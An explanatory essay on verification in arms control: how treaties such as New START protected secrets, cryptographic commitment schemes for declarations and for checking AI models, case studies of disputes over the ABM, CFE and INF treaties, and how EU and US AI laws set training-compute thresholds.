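New START protected some data from the public and other data from the treaty partner. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, either government could publish both sides' figures for the three totals that the treaty limited, as well as anything about its own forces. It needed agreement in the Bilateral Consultative Commission to release other information about its partner, or to release geographic coordinates, missiles' unique identifiers or site diagrams.

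These rules kept a list of targets away from third countries and terrorists, but Russia and the United States still gave each other the coordinates. Sharing the coordinates of silos probably gave away little, because satellites could find them anyway. Mobile missiles depend more on secrecy, because they survive an attack by being hard to find. The database listed a base for each mobile launcher, but the treaty did not restrict where the launcher could go when it left, so an attacker who knew the base would not necessarily know where the launcher was.

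The parties also agreed to exchange *telemetry*, the measurements a missile transmits about its performance during a test flight. Each year they would share telemetry from the same number of launches, up to five, so neither had to reveal secrets from more flights than the other.

At inspections, covers hid the design of the reentry vehicles. Inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that other objects were not nuclear, so the readings revealed nothing about how a warhead works.

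The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the two missiles as identical from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which worked because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

A detailed measurement of a warhead could give away its design. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains that governments treat the composition and quantity of a warhead's materials as military secrets. Many also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing them. The Soviet Union made a rare exception in 1989, when it let American scientists record the gamma-ray spectrum of one of its weapons in the Black Sea.

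Engineers have designed *information barriers*, which measure a warhead but show inspectors only a result such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device, but the owner worries that it secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show green. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a test that would give inspectors only the information they need to accept or reject a warhead. Such instruments would matter most in a treaty that limited warheads directly, whereas American and Russian agreements have mainly required the verified dismantling of missiles and bombers.

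### How to commit to a declaration without showing it

Warhead covers and green-light displays protect information about one object at a time, but a full declaration is riskier because it puts everything in one list. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes a way for a state to fix the contents of its declaration at the start and reveal them one entry at a time. The scheme develops an earlier proposal for warhead inventories, *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017).

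One method relies on a *hash function*, a public calculation that turns any text into a short string called a *digest*. The same text always gives the same digest, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a digest to an unpredictable text, or find two texts with the same digest.

For example, the owner of a base with four missiles could write a record for each missile, add a long random number to each record and calculate its digest. The digests below are invented and shortened; a real one might have 64 characters.

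| Missile | Secret record | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 warheads | 91d3 |
| B | 4 warheads | 07be |
| C | 1 warhead | e45a |
| D | 6 warheads | 3c18 |

The random numbers stop the inspectors from guessing. Without them, someone who knew that each missile carried between zero and ten warheads could calculate all eleven possible digests and see which one matched. The random numbers also give A and B different digests, even though they carry the same load.

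The owner now joins the digests of A and B and hashes the result, and does the same with C and D. Hashing these two new digests together gives a single top digest, which depends on all four records. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. The owner gives the inspectors only the top digest.

Later the inspectors choose missile C. The owner shows them C's record and random number, the digest of D, and the joint digest of A and B. The inspectors recalculate the top digest from these and compare it with the one they received at the start. If they match, C's record is the original. The inspectors still don't know how many warheads A, B and D carry, but the owner can't change those records either without changing the top digest.

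With such a commitment, New START's hosts would not have had to reveal every missile's load before the inspectors picked one.

The calculation does not prove that a record is true. If missile C carries three warheads but its record lists one, the record will still match its digest, and inspectors will discover the lie only when they look under the nose cone. The declaration may also be incomplete. If a fifth missile is in a shed and has no record, the checks on the other four will still succeed.

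Philippe and colleagues applied the scheme to North Korea, which has good reason to fear that a full list of its nuclear sites would be used for targeting if talks collapsed. To deal with missing sites, they cover a map of the country with 151,200 points about a mile apart. Every point has an entry in the tree, even if it only records that nothing is there. North Korea would probably have only 100 to 200 sites to declare, but outsiders could not tell which entries contained them.

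If American satellites spot a suspicious building, the United States can name its coordinates and ask North Korea to open the entry for that location in its sealed declaration. If the entry lists a site, inspectors can visit later. If the entry is empty, North Korea has to accept a special inspection to show that nothing banned is happening there. North Korea would have fixed its answer before it knew what the Americans had seen. Fixing answers in advance would have been useful in Syria, where Assad's government could amend its declaration to admit whatever inspectors had just found.

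The number of questions would need a limit, because a state that could ask about every point would soon have the whole map. North Korea would also learn from each question which places American intelligence is watching.

An entry can have several layers, so North Korea could first reveal a site's location and purpose, and reveal the number of warheads there only before an inspection. The other side contributes a random number, which proves that North Korea prepared the entry after receiving that number. Because the records describe fixed inventories, North Korea would have to stop moving weapons between sites or issue new commitments at regular intervals.

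Inspectors would learn most by choosing entries from the list at random. North Korea might insist on choosing the order itself, starting with sites others already know about. If those entries proved accurate, inspectors would still have little evidence about the rest of the list.

The secrecy also has to last, because a government can't take back a digest that others have copied. If someone later found a way to reverse the hash function, others could read the locations. If someone found a way to produce two texts with the same digest, the owner might be able to swap in a different record. Researchers have produced such a pair for an older function, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions so that one failure would not break the scheme.

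Some newer proposals would reveal even less by using *zero-knowledge proofs*, calculations that convince someone that a statement about hidden data is true without showing the data. A state might use one to prove that its committed warhead numbers add up to no more than 1,550, without opening any entry. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) uses such proofs in a "Warhead Passport" for tracking individual weapons. The proof shows only that the recorded numbers add up correctly, so inspectors would still need some way to compare the records with real warheads.

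A government could also use commitments without a treaty partner. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a state that limits its silo-based missiles and periodically shows that some silos are empty. A public source of random numbers would select the silos, and anyone with suitable satellite images could check them.

### Checking an AI model without copying it

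A model is easier to steal during an inspection than a missile, because anyone who copies the file containing its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Developers also want to protect their training methods, which could help a rival build an equally good model. Governments may want to hide how many advanced chips they have and how quickly they could put them to military use. A single data centre may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies, so permitted and restricted work can run on the same machines.

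An inspector standing next to a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. To check what the computer is doing, the inspector may need its code and data, which the owner wants to keep secret.

*Confidential computing* is an existing, partial solution. A chip runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read, and produces a signed statement identifying the program. Both parties can inspect the program beforehand, and only the agreed result leaves the protected area. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites earlier measurements in which this protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%.

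Suppose a government has 200 secret questions about biological weapons and a company has a secret model. The model answers the questions inside the protected area and only a score comes out, so the government doesn't see the weights and the company doesn't see the questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for hiding the questions: they may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew them could train a model to pass without making it safer.

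The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have tried an arrangement that lets several organisations keep their data private from one another. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach at scale today for ordinary commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because the chip makers did not design it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the same concern about existing chips.

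Even with perfect secrecy, a company could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. To help prevent this, the company could commit to the weights in use by publishing a digest of them, and the protected program could check that the model under test has the same digest. This check would not make the test better at revealing what the model can do.

For more sensitive work, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining cryptographic commitments with a data centre that both sides oversee. A state would run its computations at home while special hardware produced digests of the data and code. It would later bring the data to the shared centre, where computers would check the data against the digests, test whether the computations had followed the agreed rules, and release only the result.

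Harack and colleagues deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can spread training across many small data centres and that treaties will have to cover military secrets. They judge that states can't yet verify compliance with detailed rules about data-centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to achieve much less for AI-enabled weapons, because these weapons move around and governments are reluctant to let outsiders examine them.

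The shared centre can check only the data that a state brings to it, so it would miss a secret training job for which a data centre never produced a digest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digests of everything that enters or leaves a cluster of AI chips. Simple optical splitters would copy the signals in the cables, so neither side would have to trust a processor that the other might have tampered with. A gateway would also remove hidden messages, such as signals encoded in the timing of data packets. The paper estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The system would monitor only clusters that inspectors knew about, so a state could still hide an entire data centre.

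*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a similar system in which a jointly monitored environment examines the evidence and releases a report in an agreed format. For now, it would rely on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace some of these methods if they became practical.

Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that zero-knowledge proofs could work for training the largest models. They note that rules based on training compute currently depend on companies' own reports because no technical method exists to verify them.

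*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and tells an employer only whether the person is fit to work at heights. Earlier research had found limits on how quickly anyone can check computations that consult outside sources, even when nothing needs to be kept secret. The paper suggests that an employer might accept a slower check to keep the records private.

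### What harmless-looking data can reveal

Inspectors who may ask a state only yes-or-no questions can still learn exactly how many chips it has if they choose the questions themselves. They can first ask whether it has more than 500,000, then pick a new number after each answer to halve the remaining range. Twenty answers are enough to find any total up to about a million. Fixing the question in the treaty would prevent this.

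Other leaks are harder to foresee. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better analysis will extract more secrets from the same data. Its example is a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine these data with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements, and analyse them again years later with better AI.

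Daley fears that a state worried about such analysis would share less data, leaving the other side less certain that that state is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement would use this uncertainty to demand stricter verification, and the additional access would worry the first state even more. Better monitoring technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

That outcome is possible but not inevitable. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis lets inspectors detect cheating with less access, but it also makes the same access reveal more. If detection improves faster than exposure grows, the parties can exchange less data and still be better off. Daley's warning applies most strongly to data a state has already handed over, because the state can't take it back.

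Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the parties should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to audit what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. Technical experts would test how much information leaks when inspectors repeat their questions or combine the answers with other sources. Limits on how long inspectors keep data would reduce the risk that future analysis reveals secrets. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced unnecessary disclosure in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that a whole regime could withstand a hostile state.

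He concedes that some leakage is unavoidable and that these safeguards would slow the circle but not break it. An audit of the treaty's own data channels can't control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere, and cryptography can't determine how much uncertainty a government should accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments, and the treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests.

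## How parties settle what the words mean

Two governments can have the same data and still disagree about what a treaty requires. Russia knew, for example, that the United States had closed off 56 launch tubes on its submarines, but the two could not agree whether those tubes still counted as missile launchers under New START. Negotiators try to settle such questions before they arise, and they usually set up a commission to resolve the ones they miss.

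### Agreeing on awkward cases in advance

An *agreed statement* is a text that the parties adopt with a treaty to fix how a provision applies to a particular case. New START had ten, all part of its protocol and binding on both sides. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the second concerned four submarines that the US Navy had converted from carrying ballistic missiles to carrying cruise missiles. The United States had three years to show each submarine to Russian officials and confirm that its tubes could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Russia could then inspect the submarines up to six times in total over the life of the treaty, but none of them more than twice, to check that the Navy had not converted them back.

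Some agreed statements were less precise. In the fifth, the parties called systems for rapidly reloading missile launchers "unwarranted" and said that neither side should pursue them, but did not define "rapid". START had set the threshold at 12 hours for a silo and four for a mobile launcher. The negotiators could leave the term vague because both sides thought rapid reloading unlikely.

The parties could also look at the weapon together. At an *exhibition*, the owner of a new type of missile showed it to the other side's inspectors, who confirmed its declared characteristics and learned to tell it from existing types. The owner also had to hold an exhibition the first time it converted a launcher or bomber of a given type, and inspectors later looked for the features they had seen there. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia exhibited Avangard, a gliding weapon launched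 by an ICBM, in November 2019. *A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) notes that Russia accepted that Avangard counted because its booster was already an accountable ICBM.

Article VIII of New START required a party that thought its own actions could be ambiguous to take steps to prevent a misunderstanding, for example by explaining them in advance. If Russia was about to put many of its missiles on higher alert for an exercise, it could tell the United States before American satellites noticed. But only the acting government decided whether its actions were ambiguous, so a government with something to hide could decide that they weren't.

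Unlike all of these, unilateral statements don't change anyone's rights or duties under a treaty. The day before New START was signed, Russia stated that an American build-up of missile defences could justify its withdrawal. The United States replied that its defences were not meant to affect the strategic balance with Russia. The Soviet Union had similarly stated that American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could be a reason to leave START. When the United States announced that withdrawal in 2001, Russia stayed in START.

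### What the commission could do

Either government could call a session of New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, and the technical changes agreed there needed no approval from the US Senate or the Russian parliament. In 2012, for instance, the commission adopted agreements on how much missile telemetry to exchange, how to acquire the equipment to play it back, and how to use tamper-detection devices, according to a list from the International Panel on Fissile Materials. The commission could not raise the ceiling of 1,550 warheads, because that would have changed a substantive obligation and required an amendment.

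Inspectors settled some questions without involving the commission. After each visit they wrote a factual report, in which they could record anything ambiguous and the hosts could add an explanation. Both sides signed the report, so if a question went to the commission, both delegations had the same record of what the inspectors had seen.

However, the commission had no judge and could not outvote either government. It also couldn't make either one delay deploying a disputed new weapon or using a new method for converting launchers or bombers. A government had to discuss such a method and demonstrate it if asked, but could keep using it. A deadlock therefore usually favoured the government that had already acted.

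The commission's work was confidential, which made it easier for a government to give way without embarrassment. Confidentiality also means outsiders know most about the disputes that governments failed to settle quietly, so the four cases below probably make consultation look less effective than it was.

### Whether the missile-defence treaty allowed space lasers to be tested

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of any such defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land vehicles, as NTI summarises it. Three pieces of text later caused trouble:

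- Article II defined an ABM system as a system to counter strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars.
- Article V applied to "ABM systems or components".
- Agreed Statement D said that if someone created ABM systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, the parties would discuss specific limits on them.

In 1983 Ronald Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which included work on lasers and particle beams in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test such weapons. The next day Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, sent him a memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, pointing out that the administration had until then told Congress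 and US allies that Article V prohibited developing and testing these weapons, whatever physical principles they used.

McFarlane's new, "broad" reading relied on the word "currently". If Article II described only the technology of 1972, a laser was not an ABM component, so Article V did not ban it. Only Agreed Statement D applied to it, and D did not mention testing. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in favour of SDI with the same title as Nitze's memorandum, gives the supporters' other argument, that D would be superfluous if Article II already covered future technology.

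Under the traditional, "narrow" reading, Article II of the ABM Treaty defined ABM systems by their function, and the interceptors, launchers and radars it listed were only current examples. A laser that could shoot down missiles was therefore an ABM system, and neither side could test it in space. Agreed Statement D still had a purpose under this reading, because the treaty allowed both sides to develop and test fixed land-based defences, and D stopped them from deploying a land-based laser before they had agreed on limits. Soviet negotiators also regarded D as a ban on deployment, according to an American official's summary in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

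The narrow reading is more convincing because it gives every provision an effect and matches what American officials had said about the treaty for 13 years. The broad reading would also, oddly, have barred a country from testing an ordinary interceptor in space but allowed it to test a laser there for the same job.

No commission decided the question. The Reagan administration maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but kept its tests within the narrow one, and Congress refused to fund tests that went further. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

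In a 1987 conversation recorded in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze, one of the negotiators, said that the choice between the broad and narrow readings was not the central issue. John Rhinelander, who had been the American delegation's legal adviser, agreed and said that the real issue was what counted as a "component". Even under the narrow reading, a weak laser on a satellite might be either a component of a missile defence or merely a scientific instrument.

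Nitze and the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov had discussed listing the new technologies and setting a threshold for each. The treaty already set one for some radars, at 3 million for the average power in watts multiplied by the antenna area in square metres. A 50,000-watt radar would be below the threshold with a 40-square-metre antenna (2 million) and above it with a 100-square-metre antenna (5 million). With a similar threshold for lasers, both governments would have known before a launch whether a test was legal, but they never agreed on one.

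The parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty later tried to use numbers to distinguish defences against short-range missiles, which the treaty allowed, from defences against long-range ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, a system with interceptors slower than 3 km per second would be exempt if its owner never tested it against targets faster than 5 km per second with ranges above 3,500 km. The same test limits applied to systems with faster interceptors, which worried Russia more, but each country would judge for itself whether those systems complied with the treaty, so their status remained unsettled. The agreements were signed in 1997 but never took effect, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

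### Soviet tanks in naval units

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, divided its 22 signatories into two groups, corresponding to NATO and the Warsaw Pact. It limited their tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing, officials exchanged books of military data in Vienna.

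American officials soon told President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. The Soviet Union had declared 20,694 tanks, about half the 41,580 it had in the area in 1988. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks and moved another 8,000 east, many of them beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. The Soviet foreign minister had described these movements in an October letter. By January 1991, American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the gap to 2,000 to 3,000 items, and this part of the dispute faded, according to a history of the treaty on the Federation of American Scientists website.

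A second problem was that the Soviet military had transferred three motor rifle divisions to its naval infantry and given other army equipment to new "coastal defence" forces. It argued that these weapons no longer counted because the treaty did not cover naval forces. It also wanted to exclude armoured vehicles that guarded its nuclear missiles, calling them internal security equipment.

The dispute was over Article III, which contained the counting rules. It covered *all* weapons of the five kinds in the area, with exceptions for items such as museum pieces and weapons awaiting export, but none for tanks that belonged to a navy. The countries had agreed to leave naval forces out of the negotiations, which gave the Soviet argument some basis, but being under naval command doesn't make a tank on land a naval weapon. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading, according to the US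 government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

In December the American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept the exclusion "over my dead body!" Bush refused to send the treaty to the Senate. The Soviet Union offered to count half of the roughly 5,000 disputed weapons, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty* reported, but the United States did not accept. In May 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev sent the chief of his general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*.

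The two governments reached a settlement that the 22 countries adopted in Vienna on 14 June:

| Units | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Capped, with equal cuts |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Capped, with equal cuts |
| Missile forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Capped, no cuts |

The naval units could keep their 3,738 weapons, but the Soviet Union had to make equal additional cuts. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* gave the new tank ceiling as 13,150, including naval tanks. The naval units had 933 tanks, so the rest of the Soviet forces in the area could have at most 12,217. Other countries could also demand inspections of the naval units.

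Neither side had to admit that it had misread Article III. The Soviet Union made its promises in a legally binding statement "outside the framework of the Treaty", and the other 21 countries issued matching statements. The drafters referred to weapons "in the Treaty-limited categories", which let the Soviet Union accept a limit on the naval tanks without conceding that the treaty already required one.

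Even the settlement needed interpreting, because it required the Soviet Union to destroy or convert half of 933 tanks within the treaty's area, which is 466.5 tanks. The American lawyers pointed this out, the Soviet negotiators said it was absurd to destroy half a tank, and the two sides agreed on 467.

The treaty's commission, the Joint Consultative Group, met almost continuously during the dispute. But the Soviet Union conceded after direct talks with the United States, which was delaying ratification. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two powers were settling a 22-country treaty between themselves.

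### The conversions that Russia could not confirm

New START let a party remove a launcher or bomber from its totals by converting it so that it could no longer launch ballistic missiles or carry nuclear weapons. The protocol required a conversion method that let the other party "confirm the results of the conversion". When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia said it could not confirm the American conversions of 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers. The United States had declared 800 launchers and bombers, the maximum, so counting those 97 would have raised its total to 897.

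The United States converted four missile launch tubes on each of 14 submarines. According to *New START controversies* (2018), by the arms-control analyst Pavel Podvig, crews removed the gas generators that eject the missile and bolted the tubes shut. Russia objected that crews could undo this. The United States answered that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes for as long as the treaty lasted.

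At first Podvig thought Russia probably had a point, since a right to confirm the results seemed to imply that Russia had to be satisfied with them. He became less sure after readers pointed him to the detailed procedures in the protocol. The protocol allowed a party either to narrow or shorten a tube so that no missile would fit, or to remove parts needed for a launch, so the text supported the American choice of method.

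It was less clear that Russia could confirm the result. According to Vaddi and Acton, the United States would not let inspectors verify that the parts were gone, and the steel cover kept inspectors from seeing whether the tube could still hold a missile. They think the United States chose the method in good faith but would probably have raised the same objection in Russia's place. Russia's case was strong on this point, because inspectors who can't check whether a part has been removed have to take the owner's word for it.

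The ninth agreed statement had covered these submarines. It allowed a submarine to have both converted and working tubes, required the owner to exhibit one of each, and kept the converted tubes open to inspection, but it let the owner choose the conversion method. On the four cruise-missile submarines, by contrast, the United States had made the tubes shorter and narrower, and Russia accepted that they could not launch ballistic missiles. Vaddi and Acton argue that using the same method on the other submarines would probably have avoided the later dispute.

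The problem with the bombers was harder to fix. The United States cut the wiring that arms nuclear weapons and removed a switch, but kept the attachment points because conventional weapons use them too. Russia proposed keeping the converted bombers at bases without nuclear facilities. The treaty did not require this, and the United States refused.

Russia also complained about four silos that the United States called "training silos". The treaty counted any "full-scale" silo launcher used for training. The United States argued that a replica that can't launch a missile is not a full-scale launcher, and Podvig largely agreed. But the same silos had been reported as training launchers under the old START treaty, so he thought the United States should show what had changed.

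The consultative commission discussed the conversions for years without result. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement recording their disagreement, but could not complete it. Russian officials told American lawmakers in a letter that the problems could hurt talks on extending the treaty, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019). Russia still agreed to the extension in 2021. The dispute remained open in late 2023, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *New START's Uncertain Future*, and by then the consultative commission had stopped meeting.

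The military stakes were modest because, as Podvig pointed out, the United States could add many warheads to its existing missiles whether or not it reopened the 56 tubes. But Russia had to meet the same limit of 800, and it saw the United States meeting that limit with launchers that Russia could not check.

### How far the 9M729 could fly

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. It defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance the missile could cover in its standard design before it ran out of fuel, so testing a long-range missile over a short distance did not make it legal.

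In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia at first said it did not know which missile the United States meant. It later acknowledged the 9M729 but said its maximum range was 480 km, just below the limit.

Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained the American case in November 2018. He said Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well beyond 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to shorter distances. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Each set of tests could seem legal separately, but according to Coats, together they gave Russia a banned missile on a mobile ground launcher.

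The treaty's Special Verification Commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, and the United States was reluctant to reveal how it had tracked the tests. In January 2019 Russia showed journalists and foreign officers what it said was the missile's launch canister, along with a diagram. The display could not settle the dispute, because nobody can tell from a canister how much fuel is in the missile or how quickly its engine burns it.

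NATO backed the American accusation, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine and that, according to Ukrainian officials, one had flown more than 1,200 km. That distance fits the American account much better than a range of 480 km, although Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended.

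Russia made its own accusations, chiefly that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States replied that the launchers lacked the equipment and software to do so. Here too the governments disagreed about what a piece of equipment could do, and they had no agreed way to find out.

### What agreeing in advance can prevent

Unclear words mattered most in the ABM dispute. A definition without the word "currently", or an Agreed Statement D that mentioned testing, would have left the broad reading with little support. But American officials found the ambiguity only after the government had begun to want to test lasers in space, and better drafting would not have changed that.

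The conversion dispute was probably the most avoidable of the four. Both sides knew that the United States would convert some of the tubes on its existing submarines, and a method that Russia accepted was available. As Podvig understands it, the negotiators left the procedures flexible partly because Russia had complained about the cost of START's stricter ones. This flexibility saved money, but it postponed the argument until the United States had finished the conversions and had little reason to redo them.

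The argument over the missing Soviet tanks was mostly about facts, and better information largely ended it. But in the dispute over the reassigned divisions, the Soviet general staff was trying to avoid a rule that every other signatory understood in the same way. The clear text did not stop the general staff, but it helped keep the other 21 countries together and let Secretary of State James Baker put the complaint in one sentence: "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." If Article III had been vague, some of the 21 might have accepted the offer to count half the weapons.

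The parties to the INF Treaty disputed the facts about Russia's 9M729 missile, not the definition of range, which was clear. If the American account is right, the dispute arose because Russia was unwilling to comply. Negotiators could have agreed in 1987 on what a suspected party had to show, such as the size of the fuel tank and a test of the engine. Russia might still have refused, or shown a different missile. But a refusal would at least have broken a specific rule, as North Korea did when it kept inspectors away from its waste stores, and other governments could have judged it without seeing American intelligence.

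Definitions are hardest to settle for weapons that don't exist yet, because nobody can exhibit them. Vaddi and Acton propose that a future treaty should count every new kind of strategic weapon automatically, so that the commission would discuss only how to inspect it. An agreed statement would specify, for example, that nuclear-armed intercontinental cruise missiles launched from the ground count and that non-nuclear cruise missiles don't. Each government would also declare every year which possible new kinds it was developing. A government could then no longer keep a new weapon outside the limits just by refusing to agree in the commission. It would have to claim an exemption on factual grounds, for instance by insisting that its new cruise missile was not nuclear.

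## How AI rules count computing power

To define the most powerful AI models, the European Union, California and New York start from training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). They do so because they have to write the definition before they know what the next models can do. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it infeasible to list precisely the capabilities a general-purpose model must have.

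Developers can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before it begins, because they have to book the chips and choose the model's size in advance. Large runs are also hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit models by capability, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes limits on compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

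### Two ways to estimate a training run

One estimate starts from the model. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and *tokens* are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then needs about four more operations per parameter to work out the adjustments. That gives a total of about

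C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If 16,000 H100s run at 40% utilisation for 66 days, they also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

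The two estimates draw on different records, so an auditor can check one against the other, much as American analysts compared New START's notices with its six-monthly database. Each estimate is prone to its own errors. For example, some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 600 billion into the formula would give 5.4 × 10^25, which is fifteen times too high.

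The Commission lets developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within the allowed error. As with the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, an honest party near the threshold can be on the wrong side of it without knowing it.

### Where the thresholds are

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses two thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks competently. It comes from the Commission's non-binding guidelines and applies only to models that generate language or turn text into images or video. Even for these models, exceeding the threshold only suggests that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition, even if its developer used 10^24 FLOP. The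 Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). It raised the figure after deciding that some of its reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks the model poses to society. The consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces, keeps the same figure.

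California set its threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Because the definition includes integer operations, a developer can't avoid the law by training with whole-number arithmetic. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

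New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a second condition, that the computing had cost more than $100 million. Whether the law covered a model would therefore have depended on the price of chips. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 70 million hours of H100 time, which costs $140 million at $2 an hour but $98 million at $1.40. At the lower price, the law would not have covered the same model.

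New York dropped the cost condition and adopted California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

### What goes into the total

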